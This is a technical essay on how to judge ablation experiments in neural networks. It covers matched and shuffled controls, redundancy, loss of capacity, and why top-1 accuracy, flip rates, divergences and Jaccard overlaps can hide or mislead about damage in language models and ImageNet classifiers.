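Accuracy was a poor measure of damage in both of Huang's tasks. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying examples right but failed all 200 attempts to add two numbers between 1 and 20. Damage can't lower an accuracy of zero, and a model with near-perfect accuracy can become much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer. On the copying task this averaged −0.83, a probability of about 44 percent, which was nearly always enough to rank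 the right word first.

In the main experiment, Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to find the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and the other half to measure their effect. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random draws of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched draws, which replaced each selected head with another from the same layer. The random draws averaged 0.029 and the layer-matched draws 0.051, and no draw of either kind reached 0.412.

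This shows that the effect is reproducible, but the selected heads were almost certain to cause more damage than the controls. Huang had chosen them for the damage they caused, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. The same controls would be more informative in guided ablation, which selects units by their sensitivity rather than by measured damage. They would also need more computation. Huang's 1,000 draws needed no new runs because he averaged effects already measured for single heads, but those averages don't show what happens when five heads are removed at once.

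Whether the five heads matter for copying in particular is less clear. Removing them harmed copying more than addition, by 0.139 nats, but about 8 percent of the random draws showed at least as large a difference. Huang then ran a larger experiment with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27 percent of the random draws matched it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the difference was 0.492 nats and no random draw matched it. The evidence for specificity is therefore good in DistilGPT2 but weak in the larger model, even though the selected heads easily beat both kinds of control in both models.

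### Large activations

The most damaging groups of units in Hayne and colleagues' experiments were highly active, so zeroing them was a bigger intervention. A fair control group has to be equally active.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used controls of this kind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Some features are active only for one word and its variants. Cho and colleagues removed such a feature by subtracting its direction, scaled by its current strength, and recorded the change in the model's raw score for that word. The controls were other features from the same autoencoder whose average strength when active was within a factor of two of the removed feature's.

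Removing the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also divided the features into four groups by activation strength. On a scale where 0 means no difference from the controls and 1 means that removing the single-word feature always did more harm, the difference was between 0.27 and 0.43 in the weakest group and between 0.69 and 0.83 in the strongest. Strong activations therefore add to the effect but don't fully explain it.

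These controls were lenient, however. A random feature is usually unrelated to the word and may not even be active where the word occurs. The controls' median effect was close to zero in every combination. Cho and colleagues therefore tried a harder comparison, with features whose directions were closest to the word's own input vector. Removing the single-word features still did significantly more harm in eight of the nine layers they tested, but the gap could be much smaller. In one early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single-word feature lowered the score by 1.91 on average, compared with 1.32 for one of the closest alternatives. Even these alternatives were much less aligned with the word than the single-word features were, so a closer match might have narrowed the gap further.

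Zhao and colleagues matched whole sets of neurons, in the study of models that judge whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. For each of the eight selected sets with the largest effects, they drew 20 control sets with the same number of neurons in every layer, a similar frequency of activity and a similar average activation. They compared the effect *x* of the selected set with the mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation *s* of the *K* control sets:

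$$t = \frac{x - \bar y}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/K}}$$

In MiniCPM-o-4.5, removing one selected set of units changed the log-odds of an "impaired" judgement by −2.63. Removing activity-matched sets changed it by −0.64 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.86, which gives a *t* of about −2.26 and a p-value of about 0.035. Random sets matched only by size and layer shifted the judgements by no more than 0.17 on average, so the selected set stood out even more against them.

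Six of the eight sets passed this harder test. In one of the two failures, most of the activity-matched sets shifted the judgements further than the selected set did, and in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't attribute the effects of their selected sets solely to the contrast between healthy and impaired speakers.

The most sensitive units in an image classifier are not necessarily the most active. Comparing average activation inside and outside the sensitivity mask at each checkpoint would show whether the mask also needs activity-matched controls.

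### Lost capacity

Any network fails if it loses enough of its parts, whatever those parts do. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) brought models close to that point with a small lesion. They zeroed the top 1 percent of the parameters that mattered across languages, and the correlation between the models' predictions and the recorded brain activity of people listening to a story fell by 60 percent.

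But the lesion also raised the perplexity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among, and guessing evenly among all of Qwen's word pieces would give only about 150,000. A model this damaged would do badly at nearly everything, so its failure to predict brain activity reveals little about what the zeroed parameters did. Cui and colleagues compared it with a randomly damaged model, which controls for the number of parameters removed but controls for the general collapse only if the random damage was just as destructive. Their lesions of language-specific parameters are better evidence because the models still worked afterward.

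Removing an equal number of random units can reproduce most of a large ablation effect. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model in which some units compute "A and B" or "A and not B". Removing all of these logical units raised the loss by 3.20 nats early in training and by 5.16 nats at the end. Removing the same number of ordinary units raised it by 1.11 nats early on and by 4.63 nats at the end, when the damage was 90 percent of that from removing the logical units. Most of the increase over training therefore came from the model's growing dependence on its units in general, rather than on logic.

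Varying the dose (the number of units removed) also helps separate the effect of guidance from that of lost capacity. At high doses, guided and random masks both push accuracy towards chance, so the difference between them disappears. The difference should be clearest at low doses, where a random mask does little harm. Kharyuk and colleagues zeroed at least a tenth of the activations in every ablation, whereas Zhao and colleagues ablated 0.5 percent of neurons in their main experiments and also tried 0.1 and 1 percent.

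Removing more neurons usually had a larger effect in their study, but not always. In one case, with the model Kimi-Audio, removing 0.1 percent of the neurons raised the average probability of an "impaired" judgement by 0.152, and removing 0.5 percent raised it by 0.267. Removing 1 percent raised it by only 0.064, even though this largest set contained the other two. The additional neurons must have offset most of the effect, so a test that removes only one fraction of the neurons can miss an influential group.

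The comparison should be between masks, not between images. A network gives the same output each time it processes the same input, so any two masks produce slightly different results, and with enough images even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. When Zhao and colleagues tested their random sets across individual recordings, between 75 and 95 percent of them differed significantly from the other random sets. With 50,000 validation photographs, almost any sensitivity mask would pass such a test.

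### Small effects from units that matter

Oskin's model also illustrates the opposite error. One of its logical units distinguishes frequent function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing this unit changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, which makes it look useless. But many other units contribute to the same direction in the layer's output. To remove the direction itself, one subtracts from the output *a* whatever part lies along it:

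$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d$$

where *d* is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. This cost 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal norm. For another direction, which marks sentence boundaries, the factor was 228.

If 100 units together produce a score of 5 by adding 0.05 each, removing the direction they share lowers the score to 0. Removing one unit lowers it only to 4.95, so single-unit ablation would rank all 100 as unimportant.

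The factor of 148 needs some caution because it depends on how little a random direction matters. The layer's output may also vary much more along the shared direction than along a random one of equal length, which would make removing the shared direction a bigger intervention. A random direction with the same variance as the shared one would be a better control, for the same reason that units need activity-matched controls.

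Redundancy can extend across layers. In Oskin's model, removing the logical units from one layer at a time does damage that adds up to about 3.5 nats, well below the 5.16 nats from removing them from all the layers together. Gao and colleagues found a redundant pair of layers in a circuit that counts how deeply a list is nested, where the second layer mostly amplified the first layer's signal. Zeroing the second layer's contribution did 0.004 nats of damage per word piece, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal did only 0.0007, so most of the information in the second layer's output was available elsewhere.

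Cho and colleagues found signs of redundancy within a single layer. After removing a single-word feature, they read the model's ranking of words directly from the same layer. With LlamaScope autoencoders, the word's rank number at most doubled for 96 to 98 percent of the features. They call this recovery, but the reading came before any later layer could compensate, so what remained in the layer must have kept the rank stable. A stable rank could also mean that a feature does nothing, and the rank almost never changed for the control features. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the single-word features clearly lowered the model's final score for the word, so redundancy is the better explanation there.

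Later layers can also compensate for damage. Suppose units *a* and *b* both detect stripes, and a later unit computes max(0, *b* − *a*). The score for "tiger" is *a* plus the later unit's output. If *a* and *b* are both 4, the later unit gives 0 and the score is 4. If a researcher then sets *a* to 0, the later unit gives 4 and the score stays at 4. If the researcher also holds the later unit at its original value of 0, the score falls to 0, which shows the direct effect of *a*.

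Layers that rescale their input to a fixed overall size, which are standard in language models, compensate more simply. Such a layer turns contributions of 3 and 4, which have a combined size of 5, into 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first contribution, the second becomes 1. ResNet18's batch normalisation doesn't compensate this way, because its scaling factors are fixed after training.

Guided masks remove many similar units together, so redundancy is less of a problem than in single-unit ablation. Even so, a mask that had no effect on colour processing would be weak evidence against the sensitivity estimates, unless removing the shared colour direction also had no effect.

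### Controls for guided masking

The most useful control for a sensitivity mask is a shuffled version of the same map. Shuffling keeps all the sensitivity values at a checkpoint but assigns them to different activations. A threshold mask made from the shuffled map then removes exactly as many activations as the original, and the raw and inverse masks multiply activations by the same set of factors. Different shuffles test different parts of the map:

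| Shuffle within a checkpoint | What it also preserves | What the real map needs to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual values across all units and positions | Nothing else | Any information about units or positions |
| Whole maps between units | The spatial patterns | Information about which units are sensitive |
| Whole maps between units of similar activity | The spatial patterns and, roughly, the activity of the marked units | Information about units beyond their activity |
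| Positions within each unit's map | Each unit's average sensitivity | Information about where a unit is sensitive |

Swapping whole maps is especially important for erasing, because it would show whether the maps' shared shape is enough to explain the damage. Shuffling positions within a map breaks smooth regions into scattered points, so shifting the whole map sideways might be a fairer comparison.

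Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a related control in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They found that the number of neurons that respond alike in independently trained models grows predictably with model size. To test whether the matching procedure itself produced this trend, they repeated it with untrained networks and with inputs permuted so that the activations they compared no longer came from the same inputs. The trend disappeared in both cases.

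One can also shuffle before estimating the sensitivities. Zhao and colleagues repeated their selection of neurons after randomly reassigning the labels "healthy" and "impaired". The true labels gave larger contrasts than any of the shuffled ones, but the shuffled selections still contained some of the same neurons, so some neurons tend to stand out regardless of the labels. For sensitivity maps, one could similarly reassign the augmentation settings at random among the recorded activations and estimate the sensitivities again. This would preserve any tendency of the estimator to favour certain units, whereas shuffling a finished map destroys it.

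Such a test is computationally feasible. Suppose it uses five ablation masks per map, 5,000 photographs and one augmentation, and runs each mask on both the clean and the altered photographs. Each map then needs 50,000 runs of the network, so one real map and 99 shuffled ones need 5 million. That is about twice the number that Kharyuk and colleagues used to estimate AlexNet's Sobol indices for the first set of augmentations. If none of the 99 shuffled maps matched the real one, the p-value would be 0.01.

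Shuffled maps don't solve the problem of unnatural activations, because the real and shuffled masks both insert zeros. Repeating the test with mean values instead would show how much the result depends on the zeros. The test should also compare the masks at doses that reduce performance on clean photographs equally. If the real mask then reduced performance on grey photographs more than the shuffled masks did, a general loss of capacity would be an unlikely explanation.

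A more direct test would use a coloured and a grey version of the same photograph. While the network processes the grey version, a researcher could replace the marked activations at one checkpoint with those from the coloured version, then repeat the test with an equally large and equally active set of unmarked activations. AlexNet loses 22 points of accuracy on grey photographs. If the marked activations carry the effect of colour, replacing them should recover more of that loss than replacing the unmarked ones. Both sets would have to be small, because replacing every activation at a checkpoint would fully restore the coloured result.

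Gao and colleagues warn that copying between paired inputs can't detect parts of a network that behave identically for both. In one of their tasks, a variable's name was the same within each pair, so the method missed the parts that copy the name. In the colour test, it would also miss units that the network needs for both coloured and grey photographs. Ablation can detect those units but can't show that they are related to colour.

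## What does top-1 accuracy hide?

Kharyuk and colleagues compared their ablated networks by top-1 accuracy, the share of 50,000 validation photographs for which a network ranks the correct class first. This share can stay almost the same while the network's behaviour changes a great deal. The damage may fall on a few of the 1,000 classes, new errors may cancel out new correct answers, or the scores may change without changing which class ranks first.

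### Averaging over classes

AlexNet correctly classifies about 28 of the 50 validation images in each class. Suppose a mask makes it fail on every image of five such classes and changes nothing else. The network loses 5 × 28 = 140 correct answers out of 50,000, so its accuracy falls only from 56.31 to 56.03 percent. It can no longer recognise five kinds of object, but its accuracy would be the same if it had instead lost one correct answer in each of 140 classes.

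Larger losses are just as ambiguous. A drop of 20 points means that the network classifies 10,000 fewer images correctly. It might have lost 10 images in every class, which would suggest a general loss of capacity, or all 28 it had classified correctly in each of 357 classes, which would suggest that the mask removed something those classes need.

Averaging can also hide a change in which classes a mask affects most. Suppose a mask lowers a network's top-1 accuracy by 40 points on fruit and 10 on vehicles when the photographs are in colour, but by 10 on fruit and 40 on vehicles when they are grey. If the two groups are equally large, overall top-1 accuracy falls by 25 points in both cases, so it doesn't show that colour and the mask interact.

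### The dispute over selective units

In 2018, two groups of researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about selective units because one averaged over classes and the other did not. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Ari Morcos and colleagues, examined whether networks depend more on their selective units than on the rest. Morcos and colleagues studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose.

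Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. In the digit network, its Spearman correlation with the damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm, though this trend came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them could mislead researchers.

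They used the loss to measure damage, and for the ImageNet network they reported top-5 rather than top-1 accuracy. But these measures also average over classes, so they have the same weakness.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or on Places. Places has 365 kinds of scene, with 200 validation images of each. After removing a unit, they recorded the drop in accuracy both overall and for each class.

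One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. On 73,000 validation images, the overall drop amounts to about 146 images. Youth hostels account for 46 of them and bedrooms for 30, so roughly half the net loss comes from two classes out of 365. (The share is uncertain because, with rounding, the total could be anywhere from 73 to 219 images.)

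Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but for more than half the units it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions (random mixtures of a layer's units). Chance inflates the worst result in both cases, but removing single units still did more harm to the worst-hit class than removing random directions did.

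They also removed groups of units, at each step adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. This comparison favours the chosen units because they were picked for the damage they caused, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

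The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing units that are more selective tends to do less harm to overall accuracy, but found that it does more harm to accuracy on the worst-hit class. So which units count as important depends on whether one averages over classes. The same applies to sensitivity, because if only a few classes depend on colour, ablating the units most sensitive to colour removal could ruin accuracy on those classes while barely changing overall top-1 accuracy.

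### Uneven damage without guidance

Random damage can also reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained the same small network on three collections of images, each with ten classes: handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and clothing. They removed a random half of the units in one layer, repeated this with 100 random selections, and averaged the change in accuracy for each class.

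Ablating the first convolutional layer of the network for Japanese characters lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and by 0.4 on another. Because there are ten classes, the worst-hit one contributes 3.1 points to the drop in overall accuracy. The same drop in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would contribute only 0.03 points.

In the digit network, too, the average damage differed greatly between classes, with 7 the most affected and 3 the least. These figures average over 100 random selections, so the differences arise because some classes are more fragile, not because of which units were chosen. If a colour-removal mask ruins five classes, a random mask of the same size might ruin the same five, so per-class results need comparison with random masks as much as overall accuracy does.

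Classes with higher error rates before the damage tended to lose more accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.6 for the characters, 0.48 for the clothing and 0.26 for the digits. But with only ten classes in each network, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

Meyes and colleagues also removed single units and measured how far the effect was concentrated in one class:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{else}}}$$

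Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in accuracy for any class and $\Delta_{\text{else}}$ is the average change for the others. A unit scores 0.5 if removing it lowers accuracy by 30 points for one class and by an average of 10 for the others, but it also scores 0.5 if the drops are 0.3 and 0.1 points. The index therefore describes the pattern of the damage but not its size. The most active units, the most selective units and the units whose removal did the most damage formed different groups, and Meyes and colleagues concluded that none of these properties is enough to show a unit's importance.

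Compression has uneven effects on much larger networks. It shrinks a network by removing weights (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantisation). In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of a 50-layer ImageNet classifier at each level of pruning. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction among the 30 pruned copies differed from that among 30 unpruned copies.

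The unpruned copies averaged 76.68 percent for top-1 accuracy and 93.25 percent for top-5 accuracy. The table gives the losses from those levels.

| Weights removed | Loss of top-1 accuracy (points) | Loss of top-5 accuracy (points) | Classes with a disproportionate change | Images with a new most common prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.39 | 170 | 2,193 |
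| 70% | 1.66 | 0.82 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 4.08 | 2.15 | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered top-1 accuracy by less than one point and changed top-5 accuracy even less, but accuracy on 170 classes changed disproportionately. The losses were more concentrated than the gains, so a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

Chance may explain much of the smaller counts. Hooker and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.05, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so 68 is not many more than expected. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but changed the most common prediction for 2,019 images, so much of that count may also be noise. The counts for 90 percent pruning are far above both 50 classes and 2,019 images.

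A new prediction can still be correct. In one study, 85 participants judged that 59 percent of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40 percent of the others. They found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the others. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one answer to the other has lost little, even if top-1 accuracy counts the change as an error.

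### Errors that cancel

If damage turns a share *L* of the answers from right to wrong and a share *G* from wrong to right, accuracy changes by *G* − *L*. Researchers call the share that switched in either direction, *G* + *L*, the flip rate. When *G* and *L* are equal, accuracy stays the same however large they are.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured how often compressing a language model flips its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Storing the weights and activations of one model, Cohere-r-plus, as 8-bit numbers left its accuracy on school maths problems unchanged at 69.522 percent, but 12.4 percent of its answers flipped, half in each direction.

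Compression repairs as many answers as it breaks because models tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so small disturbances change these more often. This makes up for the fact that, on a multiple-choice question with four options, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right, while any change to a correct answer makes it wrong.

In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the gap in probability between the two leading options on a multiple-choice exam averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing the model to 4-bit numbers changed 5.0 percent of its correct answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. The published figures imply the following changes for every 1,000 questions:

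| Change | Questions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 32 |
| Wrong to right | 24 |
| One wrong answer to another | 24 |
| Net loss of correct answers | 8 |

About 80 answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Half of the wrong answers that changed became correct, whereas we would expect a third to do so if the model chose among the other options at random.

ResNet18 chooses among 1,000 classes, but when it misclassifies an unaltered photograph, the correct class is among its next four choices 64 percent of the time. Ablating units could therefore correct many of these errors by accident.

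Newer work suggests that such cancellation is common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares 1,707 published evaluations of compressed models with those of the originals. In 145 of them, accuracy was unchanged, but a median of 7.2 percent of answers had switched. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers had become wrong and 34 had become right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that compression mostly affects examples on which the original model had low confidence, which fits Dutta and colleagues' explanation.

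The flip rate can't replace accuracy, because it counts harmful and helpful changes alike. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two pruning methods that changed nearly the same share of a model's word choices. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Both *L* and *G* should therefore be reported for a guided ablation mask, since together they give the flip rate and the change in accuracy.

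### Changes behind the first-ranked class

Damage can change a network's scores substantially without changing its top prediction. In the earlier husky example, malamute led with a score of 9.1 and husky came second with 8.7. If the five classes in that example were the only ones, the usual conversion to probabilities would give malamute 57 percent and husky 38 percent. If a mask then lowered the husky score to 6.5, just above the 6.0 for grey wolf, husky's probability would fall to 6 percent, but it would still rank second. Top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy and the rank of the correct class would all stay the same, even though the network would now favor the wrong class by a much wider margin.

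AlexNet misclassifies 21,845 of the 50,000 unaltered validation photographs. For these, a mask could push the correct class from second place to last without lowering top-1 accuracy. The same floor effect made accuracy useless for the addition task in Huang's tests of GPT-2 small.

Accuracy changes only when a different class takes first place, so it can also suggest an interaction that isn't there. Suppose the correct class leads the next class by 2 units of score. Removing colour reduces the lead by 1.5, and a mask unrelated to colour reduces it by 1.

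| Photograph | Mask | Lead of the correct class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | No | 2.0 | Right |
| Coloured | Yes | 1.0 | Right |
| Grey | No | 0.5 | Right |
| Grey | Yes | −0.5 | Wrong |

The mask lowers the lead by the same amount in both cases, but it causes an error only in the grey photograph. A researcher who looked at accuracy might conclude that the mask had damaged the network's processing of colour. But a harsh augmentation leaves many photographs with a narrow lead, so almost any further damage could produce this pattern. Even comparing accuracy losses on clean and augmented photographs could therefore be misleading. It would help to measure the lead directly and to compare the mask with random masks that do equal harm on clean photographs.

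### What other measures detect

The logarithm of the correct class's probability changes whenever the network becomes more or less confident in that class. In the husky example, it falls from −0.96 to −2.74. It is a good choice for small effects, but averaging it can also hide changes that cancel out. Dutta and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to a language model's log-probabilities. With the strongest noise, the average stayed the same, but top-1 accuracy fell from 61.3 to 21.5 percent. They describe the noise only as an analogy for compression.

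Another option is to compare all the probabilities before and after the damage. If *p* is the original distribution over classes and *q* the new one, two common measures are

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The first, total variation, is the amount of probability that moves from some classes to others. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives more weight to classes whose probability changes by a large factor. For the husky photograph, total variation is 0.32 and KL divergence is 0.43. Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence ranked compressed models almost exactly as the flip rate did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981 on the multiple-choice exam.

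Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models and found that this agreement is less dependable across different models and texts. The share of first choices that changed was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, while its ratio to the square root of KL divergence varied fourfold, mainly because KL divergence is averaged over predictions. A KL divergence of 0.01 on each of 100 predictions has the same mean as a divergence of 1 on one prediction and 0 on the other 99. But the mean of the square roots is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the evenly spread change would affect far more first choices.

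Felicio's results mostly concern small changes to language models, so the factor of 1.05 may not hold for an image classifier with half its activations missing. But they are a good reason to prefer total variation when comparing divergences on clean and augmented photographs, since augmentation may change how evenly the damage is spread across the images.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
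|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | The correct class entering or leaving the top five | Changes of rank within or below the top five, and which other classes appear there |
| Rank of the correct class | Every change in its position, even when the first choice was already wrong | Changes in confidence that preserve its position, and reordering among the other classes |
| Log-probability of the correct class | Changes in confidence, even when no rank changes | Which classes gain or lose the rest of the probability |
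| Divergence between output distributions | Any change in the probabilities | Whether the change is harmful, and which classes are involved |
| Per-class accuracy | Damage to particular classes | Cancellation within a class, and changes that leave the first choice in place |
| Confusion matrix | Which classes replace the correct one | Changes behind the first choice, and changes in confidence |

Averages of the first four can still hide uneven damage across classes, so calculating them for each class too is useful. Like the average rank deficits of Hayne and colleagues, an average log-probability can depend heavily on a few images, here those whose correct class gets almost no probability.

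Kharyuk and colleagues suggest more specific measures, such as per-class accuracy and confusion matrices, because top-1 accuracy averages so strongly, most visibly in ResNet18. But averaging can't fully explain ResNet18's unusually high correlations, because the accuracies of AlexNet and VGG11 average over the same classes. Per-class results could show whether the damage to ResNet18 is similar for clean and augmented photographs, or whether it shifts between classes without changing the average.

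Those results would be noisy, however. With 50 images per class, the accuracy of a class changes in steps of 2 points. If a mask flipped 10 percent of the answers at random, from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, the net change in a class would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Among 1,000 classes, the largest drop would be around 14 points, even if overall accuracy hadn't changed. A 14-point drop in one class would mean little without random masks for comparison.

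*An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) uses the lowest class accuracy to check whether pruning makes the classifier VGG16 fail on particular classes. This measure is sensitive to the first class that fails, but once that class's accuracy reaches zero, it can't show whether other classes fail too.

Confusion matrices have even less data per entry. A matrix for 1,000 classes has a million cells, so with 50,000 photographs there is only one image for every 20 cells. Merging the classes into 20 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, would leave 400 cells with an average of 125 images each. The grouped matrix could show whether a colour-removal mask makes the network mistake fruit for balls, but not whether the mask makes it confuse two breeds of terrier.

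For guided masking, the most useful first measure would be the change in the correct class's log-probability, calculated for each class on clean and augmented photographs. It would detect damage before it causes errors and show which classes are affected. A confusion matrix for the worst-affected groups could then show what the network misclassifies them as. The final-layer outputs in the study's public archive would be enough for much of this analysis.

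## What do changes in the top five predictions reveal?

A network's last layer produces one score for each of 1,000 classes, and each score has its own sensitivity to each augmentation. Kharyuk and colleagues asked whether a damaged network would start to predict the classes whose scores are most sensitive. They looked for this shift, which they call a prediction bias, in the top five predictions.

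Their most striking result is for AlexNet. They erased a rectangle in each photograph and amplified the activations most sensitive to erasing. The five classes most sensitive to erasing, which include screen, television and monitor, then appeared among the network's top five predictions at least 27 times as often as chance would predict. But a photograph with a blank rectangle already looks a little like a photograph of a screen, so it is unclear whether amplifying those activations contributed to the result.

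### Choosing the sensitive classes

For each network and augmentation, Kharyuk and colleagues ranked the 1,000 final scores by sensitivity, once with first-order indices and once with Shapley values, and kept the top five each time. They note that the sensitivity values provide no cutoff for which classes count as sensitive, so five is only a rule of thumb. They then gave the network photographs with that augmentation applied, masked its convolutional layers with the maps for that augmentation, and compared the top five predictions for each photograph with the five sensitive classes.

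A class can be highly sensitive without ever reaching the top five. Suppose a class usually needs a score of 8 to take fifth place. If the score for "abacus" varies between 1 and 3, entirely because of rotation, its sensitivity to rotation is 1, but no rotation will bring it into the top five. If the score for "jeep" varies between 6 and 10, and rotation causes a tenth of the variance, its sensitivity is only 0.1, but rotation could easily move it in and out of the top five.

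Some classes may also be on these lists by chance. In ResNet18, the fifth-place class has a first-order index of only 0.01 for nine of the twelve augmentations, and sampling error alone could produce a value that high.

The top five classes rarely overlap between the two kinds of estimate. For erasing in AlexNet, first-order indices give screen, television, monitor, lighter and pedestal, while Shapley values give rock python, magnetic compass, paperknife, maraca and ladle. For mirroring, rotation and the elliptical blur, the two lists have no class in common in any of the three networks. Jigsaw puzzle is an exception, appearing on both of VGG11's lists for contrast. Shapley values include interactions and come from a different mixture of images, so the lists needn't be identical. But two random lists would also usually have nothing in common, and five classes out of 1,000 are too few to show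 whether the estimates broadly agree. A rank correlation across all 1,000 classes would measure that agreement.

Agreement between networks is better. According to first-order indices, screen, television and monitor are among the five classes most sensitive to erasing in both ResNet18 and AlexNet. Tree frog is among the five most sensitive to colour removal in all three networks. Three random lists of five would share a class only about once in 8,000 tries, so at least some of these sensitivities are probably real, and this evidence doesn't depend on the masks.

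### The Jaccard index and its chance level

To compare a list of sensitive classes with a list of predictions, Kharyuk and colleagues used the Jaccard index. It divides the number of members that two sets have in common by the number of distinct members in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of five with *m* members in common together have 10 − *m* distinct members, so the index is *m*/(10 − *m*). For example, ResNet18's first-order list for rotation is tray, cellular phone, military uniform, mushroom and coyote. Only coyote was also among the top five for the husky photograph in the earlier example, so the index is 1/9, even though the network was undamaged.

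Because some overlap occurs anyway, the index needs a chance level. If both sets are random selections from 1,000 classes, the probability of *m* common members is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{5}{m}\binom{995}{5-m}}{\binom{1000}{5}}$$

| Classes in common | Jaccard index | Probability for random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.5 percent |
| 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 2.5 percent |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 in 5,000 |
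| 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 8.3 trillion |

Weighting each index by its probability gives a mean of about 0.0028. Nearly all of it comes from pairs of sets that share exactly one class.

The chance level is somewhat higher for related classes. On average, a class appears in five of every 1,000 top-five lists, so five sensitive classes should fill 0.025 places per list. If they always appear one at a time, the mean index is about 0.0028. If they always appear together, all five are in one list out of 200, and the mean is 0.005. Screens, televisions and monitors look alike and will often appear in the same list, so their chance level is between these two values. A mean index of up to 0.005 is therefore possible even if the network predicts the sensitive classes no more often than others.

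### The published overlaps

The main article gives the overlaps for first-order indices and for masks that multiply the marked activations by 1.5. These masks amplify activations, so the results don't show the effect of removing them. Kharyuk and colleagues chose this table because it contains their strongest evidence, AlexNet's result for erasing. The supplement has six more tables.

Each cell in the table below gives two mean Jaccard indices. For the first, the mask amplified the most sensitive half of the activations at each checkpoint. For the second, it amplified only the most sensitive tenth.

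| Augmentation and mask | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | 0.0672 → 0.1373 | 0.0018 → 0.0009 | 0.0024 → 0.0053 |
| Sharpening | 0.0024 → 0.0028 | 0.0048 → 0.0039 | 0.0003 → 0.0018 |
| Rolling | 0.0025 → 0.0016 | 0.0023 → 0.0029 | 0.0003 → 0.0018 |
| Colour removal | 0.0033 → 0.0030 | 0.0033 → 0.0028 | 0.0139 → 0.0033 |
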